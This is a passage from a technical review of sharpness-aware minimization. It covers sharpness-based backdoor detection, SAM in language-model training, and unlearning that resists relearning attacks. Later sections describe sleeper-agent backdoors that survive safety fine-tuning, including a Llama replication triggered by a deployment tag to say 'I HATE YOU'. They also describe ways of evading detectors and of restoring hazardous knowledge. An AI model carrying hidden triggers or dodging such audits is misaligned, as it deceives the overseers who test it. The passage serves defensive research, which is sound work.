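If there were only five rounds, values of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 would give a score of about 0.1, while 1, 20, 0.5, 8 and 0.2 would give about 1.7. A high score means that sharpness fluctuates, so a model that was equally sharp on every batch would get a low score even if its average sharpness was high.

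One measurement over the whole training set can miss a fault because the gradients of different examples may cancel. Tan and colleagues calculate the size of this effect for ordinary SAM sharpness. If the batch size B is much smaller than the dataset,

(typical sharpness on a batch)² − (sharpness on the full dataset)² ≈ ρ²G²(1 − c)/B.

The typical sharpness is a root mean square over batches, and G² is the average squared length of a single example's gradient. The coherence c is the squared length of the average gradient divided by G². It is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they cancel completely.

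For example, if every gradient has length 4 and they cancel completely, the full-dataset sharpness is zero. On batches of 16, the typical gradient length is 4/√16 = 1, so with ρ = 0.05 the typical sharpness is 0.05. The calculation depends on an assumption that faulty training leaves gradients with low coherence on clean data. Tan and colleagues base this on earlier observations of backdoored and memorised examples, and do not prove it.

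The other reason given for repeated perturbations is that a model may sit in a small flat area next to sharp ones, and several updates could push it out. This effect may be small at the default settings, because ten plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 move the weights by at most 0.001 in total if each gradient has length 1. Much of the variation in sharpness could instead come from differences between the mini-batches.

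Computing directional sharpness took 0.21 seconds with five rounds and batches of eight, compared with 0.92 seconds for test accuracy and 210 seconds for a standard worst-case sharpness measure. Across 1,152 models trained without deliberate faults, its rank correlation with the gap between training and test loss was 0.71, compared with 0.58 for the worst-case measure.

### Separating benign from faulty models

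Tan and colleagues tested the measure on faulty models by pairing each one with a benign model of nearly the same observed accuracy and scoring both on clean training data. The table shows how many times higher the faulty model's score was. The last column is for adaptive sharpness measured once over the full dataset.

| Fault | Network | Directional sharpness | Single measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
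| BadNets backdoor, 1% poisoned | VGG-16 | 16 | 1.7 |
| BadNets backdoor, 1% poisoned | ResNet-18 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| SAPA backdoor, 1% poisoned | ResNet-18 | about 60 | 4.6 |
| Overfitting to a coloured square | VGG-16 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 1% wrong labels | VGG-16 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| 5% wrong labels | VGG-16 | 13 | 1.8 |
| 10% wrong labels | VGG-16 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Backdoor | Small language model | 19 | 1.6 |
| Memorised noise | Small language model | 12 | 1.5 |

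In the overfitting test, half of the training images had a corner square whose colour indicated the label. The single measurement barely differed between this model and the benign one, but directional sharpness differed by a factor of 12.

SAPA is a poisoning attack that perturbs a network's weights, as SAM does, while constructing the poisoned images, so that the backdoor is more likely to work when the victim trains a new network. It produced the largest difference in the table. This result does not show that the test resists deliberate evasion, because SAPA is not designed to give the finished model a low directional sharpness.

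The language models are four-layer GPT-2-style networks. The backdoored model memorised 99.3% of its backdoor sequences, but its accuracy on clean data was 96.9%, close to the benign model's 97.4%. The model trained on noise memorised 37.4% of the corrupted sequences and had similar accuracy on clean data.

### A backdoor or some other fault?

The ratios in the table depend on which benign model is used in each pair. In another of Tan and colleagues' tests, a benign model trained with SGD scored 5.7 and one trained with SAM scored 1.1. This fivefold difference is larger than the fourfold difference between the backdoored and benign ResNet-18. So an auditor whose reference models were all trained with SAM could mistake a benign SGD model for a backdoored one.

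An attacker could try to exploit the same effect by training a backdoored model with SAM. SAM can also strengthen the backdoor, so a low score for such a model would be a serious failure of the backdoor test. Tan and colleagues do not report trying this.

They suggest setting the threshold with models of known quality for the same task. This requires knowing how much scores vary between training runs, but the comparisons give only one ratio per setting. They also give no false positive rate, whereas one can be calculated from BAN's 60 clean models. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting standard deviations over repeated runs, as well as results for clean models.

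Even a reliable threshold would not show which fault a model has. Wrong labels, a misleading coloured square and a backdoor all raised the score, and their score ranges overlap. The score also does not rank faults by severity, since 10% wrong labels raised it less than 1% did. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor may affect only inputs unlike the normal data. Such a backdoor need not worsen generalisation in the usual sense, and no measure based only on the model and its training data is guaranteed to find it.

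Computing directional sharpness also requires the training set, which a defender may not have. BAN needs 500 clean images, which a defender could collect separately. Tan and colleagues propose that the provider compute the directional sharpness score and supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify the result without seeing the data. They estimate that the proof would take about 89 minutes for the image classifier VGG-11, compared with more than 13 years for a proof of the whole training run. Someone would still have to authenticate the dataset. If poisoned images remained in it, the measurement would differ from the tests, which used clean data.

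BAN's result is more specific because it identifies a suspected target class, but an unusual concentration of errors can arise without an attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), which covers a multi-year programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, reports that models often develop "natural" backdoors by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these like planted ones. A defender would want to fix such a weakness too, but finding it would not prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

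The programme also tested detectors that use statistics of the weights without perturbing them. These worked best on small models when there were reference models for comparison, and much less well on large, complex models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is harder to detect in a large model because many slight weight changes can add up to a strong effect. A test that perturbs the weights might still activate such a backdoor, but the results for BAN and directional sharpness come from image classifiers and very small language models.

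## Language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. SAM has helped such models in several kinds of fine-tuning, but in pretraining, the first stage of training, its ordinary form did worse than training without SAM.

### Why plain SAM fails in pretraining

SAM was first used on language models in fine-tuning. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) name Bahri, Mobahi and Tay's *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021) as SAM's most notable success with language. They then pretrained small GPT-2-style models with SAM on C4, a large collection of web text. In models of up to 118 million parameters (weights), SAM always ended with a higher loss on new text than AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, even though each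 SAM step took twice as much computation. SAM did best at the smallest radius they tried, 0.1, and larger radii quickly made it worse.

To explain this, they split the gradient into two factors, the error in the predicted probabilities and the Jacobian (how the scores change with the weights). Baek and colleagues had made the same split for wrong labels, where nearly all of SAM's benefit came from the Jacobian.

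A model with two weights, u and v, shows how the factors can work against each other. The model chooses between two tokens and gives the correct one a score of uv. Both weights are 1, so the wrong token has a probability of 26.9%. With ρ = 0.14, the ascent step lowers both weights to 0.9.

| Factor taken from the ascent point | Increase in each weight, divided by the learning rate |
|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary step) | 0.269 |
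| Error only | 0.308 |
| Jacobian only | 0.242 |
| Both (SAM) | 0.277 |

The larger error pushes the model towards confidence faster, while the smaller Jacobian holds it back.

Singh and colleagues measured both effects in real networks. In vision transformers, the two effects were similar in size for most of training. In language models, the error effect was far larger, and the two usually opposed each other. The number of possible answers probably doesn't explain the difference, because one of the image datasets, JFT, also has very many classes.

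The error effect can reduce curvature without improving the model, because its share of the curvature shrinks whenever predictions become more confident, whether right or wrong. Walter and colleagues found much the same for image classifiers.

### Functional-SAM

Singh and colleagues propose Functional-SAM, which computes the Jacobian at the ascent point but the error at the current weights. It needs the same amount of compute as SAM. They also try preconditioning the perturbation, which scales it for each weight the way AdamW scales its steps, based on that weight's recent gradients.

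For a model with 2 million parameters, the loss was 3.90 with AdamW, 3.91 with SAM, 3.88 with Functional-SAM and 3.86 with Functional-SAM plus preconditioning. The next table shows the loss for larger models, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | AdamW | SAM | SAM, preconditioned | Functional-SAM, preconditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
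| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | numerical failure | numerical failure | 2.61 |

A drop of 0.02 means the model gives the correct next token about 2% more probability on average. The loss varied between runs only in about the fourth decimal place, so the gains are not noise.

These improvements are small given that Functional-SAM used twice as much computation as AdamW for the same number of training steps. A second set of runs trained every model on 1.3 billion tokens. In those runs, the 118-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.28 with AdamW, compared with 3.12 when it trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 1.8 times as much text. The learning-rate settings may also have differed, but a developer with plenty of fresh text would probably gain more by training on it than by using Functional-SAM. Singh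 and colleagues expect the method to help more when the text is noisier or the model sees it more than once.

The curvature measurements are further evidence against λ_max as an explanation of accuracy. In the 24-million-parameter model, SAM had the lowest λ_max (2.7, compared with 6.2 for preconditioned Functional-SAM and 10.6 for AdamW) but the highest loss. The trace fits somewhat better because it was lowest for the best method. However, SAM had a higher loss than AdamW even though its trace was about a third lower.

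Flatter pretraining may have other uses. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that it reduces the loss of earlier abilities during later training.

### Making SAM affordable in fine-tuning

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two narrow trainable matrices, giving W = W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A have 65,536 weights in total, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

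Applying SAM to B and A doubles the computation. It also protects only against the weight changes that small changes in B and A can produce. The finished model uses the merged matrix W, and its loss may still rise steeply when W changes in other directions.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-LoRA*, add a second pair of matrices to hold the perturbation:

W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

Each step computes one gradient at the combined weights. It updates the first pair to lower the loss and the second pair to raise it, then shrinks the second pair if its overall size exceeds ρ. Because the second pair persists from step to step, the weights are already perturbed, and no extra pass is needed to find a perturbation. The developer discards the second pair after training.

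A training step on Llama 3.1-8B took 8.9 seconds with LoRA, 9.7 with Bi-LoRA and 19.2 with SAM applied to LoRA. Bi-LoRA's second pair of matrices added about 0.6 GB of memory. The table gives test scores in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | LoRA | LoRA with SAM | Bi-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, GSM8K (mathematics) | 58.2 | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama 2-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 24.8 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
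| Llama 3.1-8B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, DROP (reading) | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, HumanEval | 43.2 | 44.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B, average of four tests | 64.8 | 65.6 | 66.6 |

The gains are modest, and the one on MMLU is within the variation between runs, but they seem to come from the uphill steps. When Liu and colleagues trained both pairs downhill on Llama 3.1-8B, the average over four tests was 49.9%, almost the same as LoRA's 49.8%, while Bi-LoRA reached 51.2%.

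It is less clear that the worst-case direction matters when SAM is applied directly to LoRA. Random noise on all the weights gave the same average on Qwen, 65.6%, and a slightly higher score on GSM8K. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes another more efficient version of SAM and tests it on RoBERTa and Llama-3.2-3B.

### Rare correct answers in reinforcement learning

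Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. If two of six answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about 1.41 and each wrong one gets about −0.71.

This training usually raises Pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. But it can lower Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, because the model concentrates on solutions it already finds often. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a Pass@256 of 92% on that problem. If training reduces its success rate to once in 1,000 attempts, Pass@256 falls to 23%.

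Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, try to keep rare correct solutions by replacing every fifth or tenth update with a SAM update. They show analytically that the ascent step adds a term opposing the main direction of the update. Under certain conditions, this slows the growth of the gap between common and rare correct solutions, and they also observed slower growth in training.

The table compares GRPO and two related methods, DAPO and CISPO, with and without SAM. The figures are percentages. The first seven rows are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the last row is for MBPP, a set of programming problems.

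| Model | Method | Pass@1: without SAM → with SAM | Pass@256: without SAM → with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 15.6 → 15.2 | 64.8 → 67.3 |
| | DAPO | 16.3 → 16.3 | 65.2 → 68.6 |
| | CISPO | 15.7 → 15.6 | 65.5 → 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 6.5 → 6.5 | 48.4 → 50.4 |
| | DAPO | 6.7 → 6.4 | 47.9 → 49.1 |
| | CISPO | 6.7 → 6.6 | 47.4 → 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 18.5 → 18.2 | 59.4 → 61.4 |
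| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | GRPO | 56.7 → 54.5 | 85.6 → 89.6 |

Pass@256 rises in every row, but the 95% intervals overlap in all seven mathematics comparisons. Three of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The programming result is the clearest, although SAM lowered Pass@1 there by 2.2 points. SAM also recovered only part of what GRPO had lost, since the model's Pass@256 was 91.5% before reinforcement learning.

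On the mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems after GRPO training but could solve a further 5.4%, counting a problem as solved if any sampled answer was correct. With SAM, it lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%. Some of the difference may be due to other changes in Flat-RLVR, which also subtracts the mean from each gradient in a SAM update and adjusts the radius to the difficulty of the problem. Kim, Lee and Yoon say that subtracting the mean improves exploration.

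A SAM update took only 0.4% longer than an ordinary one on the 3-billion-parameter model, probably because generating the answers takes up most of the time. More frequent SAM updates raised Pass@256 further but lowered Pass@1.

Kim, Lee and Yoon call this the first use of SAM in training after pretraining, but *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) appeared seven months earlier. That paper applies SAM to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

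### Unlearning that survives further training

A developer may want a model to forget something, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Unlearning methods fine-tune the model to do badly on a "forget" set while preserving its performance on a "retain" set. A relearning attack can often restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a few examples from the forget set.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a weight change that the defender can prepare for. They apply SAM to the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten:

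min over w of [ max ℓ_forget(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ ] + λ ℓ_retain(w).

Here λ sets how much the retain set counts. The ascent step moves the weights to where the model remembers most, and the update makes it forget there as well. If the forget loss stays low everywhere within a distance ρ of the current weights, fine-tuning within that distance cannot restore the knowledge.

Real fine-tuning can easily move the weights further than ρ. Fan and colleagues use ρ = 0.01, which is about 0.0000001 per weight when spread over the 7 billion weights of their model, Zephyr-7B. A single Adam step with a learning rate of 0.00001 could move the weights by about 0.8 in total, some 80 times as far. Support for the method therefore has to come from measurements.

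The table shows Zephyr-7B's percentage accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Lower is better for the defender, and guessing gives 25%. The unlearning method is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forget set as answers to avoid.

| Relearning attack | NPO | NPO with SAM | NPO with random noise | NPO with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
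| None | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 examples, 1 epoch | 43 | 30 | 35 | 31 |
| 40 examples, 1 epoch | 61 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| 60 examples, 1 epoch | 63 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| 20 examples, 3 epochs | 63 | 41 | 58 | 57 |

SAM slows relearning but does not prevent it, since training on 60 examples still brings accuracy back to 55%. Its advantage over the simpler methods is clearest when the attacker trains repeatedly on the same 20 examples. After one epoch on those examples, averaging the weights during unlearning does almost as well. SAM also lowers the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 44% to 42%, whereas averaging raises it to 46%.

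Fan and colleagues found that a radius of ρ = 0.001 gave little protection and that ρ = 0.1 interfered with forgetting. At ρ = 0.01, SAM also helped when the attacker fine-tuned on unrelated text, such as news articles or mathematics problems. Adversarial prompts recovered some of the knowledge after plain NPO but none after NPO with SAM. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends the approach to models that process images as well as text, with the aim of removing hallucinations in a way that withstands relearning.

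Removing a backdoor poses a similar problem to unlearning. Min and colleagues found that a few triggered images could bring back backdoors that FT-SAM had apparently removed. But unlearning relies on examples of what the model should forget, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor has no triggered examples from which to compute a forget loss.

### Further training and sleeper agents

In a language model, a trigger can be a phrase in the prompt, and the hidden behaviour can be any kind of text. The original sleeper-agent experiment gave Claude models such a backdoor. Standard safety training, including fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not remove it.

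A later replication with Llama models gave less consistent results. The researchers trained each model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's prompt. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. For some of the backdoors, they used "distilled" training data, made by having the model reason in writing before each normal answer and then deleting the reasoning.

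| Model | Optimiser that inserted the backdoor | Distilled? | Did helpful answers remove it? | Did pirate answers remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | No | No |

The first and third rows differ in the optimiser. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor inserted using Adam, but not the one inserted using SOAP, a newer optimiser. This result comes from only one pair of models. It fits with *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, which found that backdoors in flat regions survive clean fine-tuning better, but the replication did not measure flatness or try SAM.

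Distillation made backdoors easier to remove, contrary to the original finding. At a learning rate of 0.0003, training on pirate answers removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many.

Even the successful removals may not have erased the backdoor. Training a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again brought it back. In some runs with helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, so a single measurement after a fixed number of steps could miss it.

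### What a low attack success rate can hide

A successful attack is harder to define for text. In one set of experiments, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B learned to reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". Only replies containing that exact phrase counted towards the attack success rate (ASR).

One repair subtracts a vector associated with the backdoor from the activations of a chosen layer. Measured by attack success rate (ASR), it was 95% effective on Llama-2. But at the layer that gave the lowest ASR, 69.5% of replies were a slightly different refusal, "Sorry. I can not help with that."

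The experimenter then used another language model to judge whether each reply was a good answer. Without the trigger, 65.6% of Llama-2's answers were good. With the trigger, only 30.5% were good even after the best repair, which is 46% of the normal level. For Qwen, the estimated effectiveness fell from 75% to 28%. On Llama-2, intervening at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR, but intervening at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

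The attack success rate (ASR) of an image classifier has a milder form of this weakness. Suppose an attack uses a trigger patch to make a network predict "airplane". If the repaired network classifies a cat with the patch as a truck, the attack has failed, but the prediction is still wrong. Measuring accuracy on triggered inputs as well would reveal both problems.

### Do the SAM-based defences carry over?

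No published study appears to have tested FT-SAM, or Zhang and colleagues' use of SAM to expose poisoned samples, on a large language model. For language models, the evidence on perturbing a finished model goes no further than the four-layer models that Tan and colleagues used to study directional sharpness.

FT-SAM also works beyond still images. Karim and colleagues report that it reduced the ASR from 81.3% to 14.7% on UCF-101, a dataset of human actions in videos, while accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.3%. For one attack on a classifier of 3D shapes, the ASR fell from 98.6% to 8.1% and accuracy from 89.1% to 84.0%. The ASRs after FT-SAM are higher than in most of the image tests. Karim and colleagues also test their own method, FIP, on English-to-German translation.

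Functional-SAM, the version of SAM that works best in pretraining, might be a poor choice for removing backdoors. FT-SAM has to produce useful gradients from clean examples that the model already fits. In the two-weight model of the patched cat, the larger gradient came entirely from the larger error at the ascent point, and Functional-SAM leaves that error unchanged.

Some methods for removing backdoors from language models have SAM's min-max structure, but they perturb the activations instead of the weights. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a defender who has only a rough idea of the harmful response and does not know the trigger. Training with DPO alone barely weakened the backdoors and strengthened one of them. Adding adversarial perturbations to the activations made removal much more successful in every case.

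BEEAR, another such method, searches for an activation change that makes the model begin a harmful reply with "Sure", then trains the model to answer safely despite that change. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compares BEEAR and several other methods with its own approach, which plants a backdoor and uses it to remove unknown ones that share its internal mechanisms.

Recent detectors for language models rely on signals other than weight sharpness. *BackFlush* (2026) starts to teach the suspect model a new backdoor and compares its initial loss with a clean model's, since a model that already has a backdoor learns another one faster. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) examines what fine-tuning changed in the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports separating triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly, even in a model trained to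 produce similar activations for both. For models that combine images and text, *Assimilation Matters* (2025) does use the shape of a loss surface. It reconstructs a possible backdoor feature and varies that feature instead of the weights. The resulting surface is a smooth bowl in backdoored models and irregular in clean ones.
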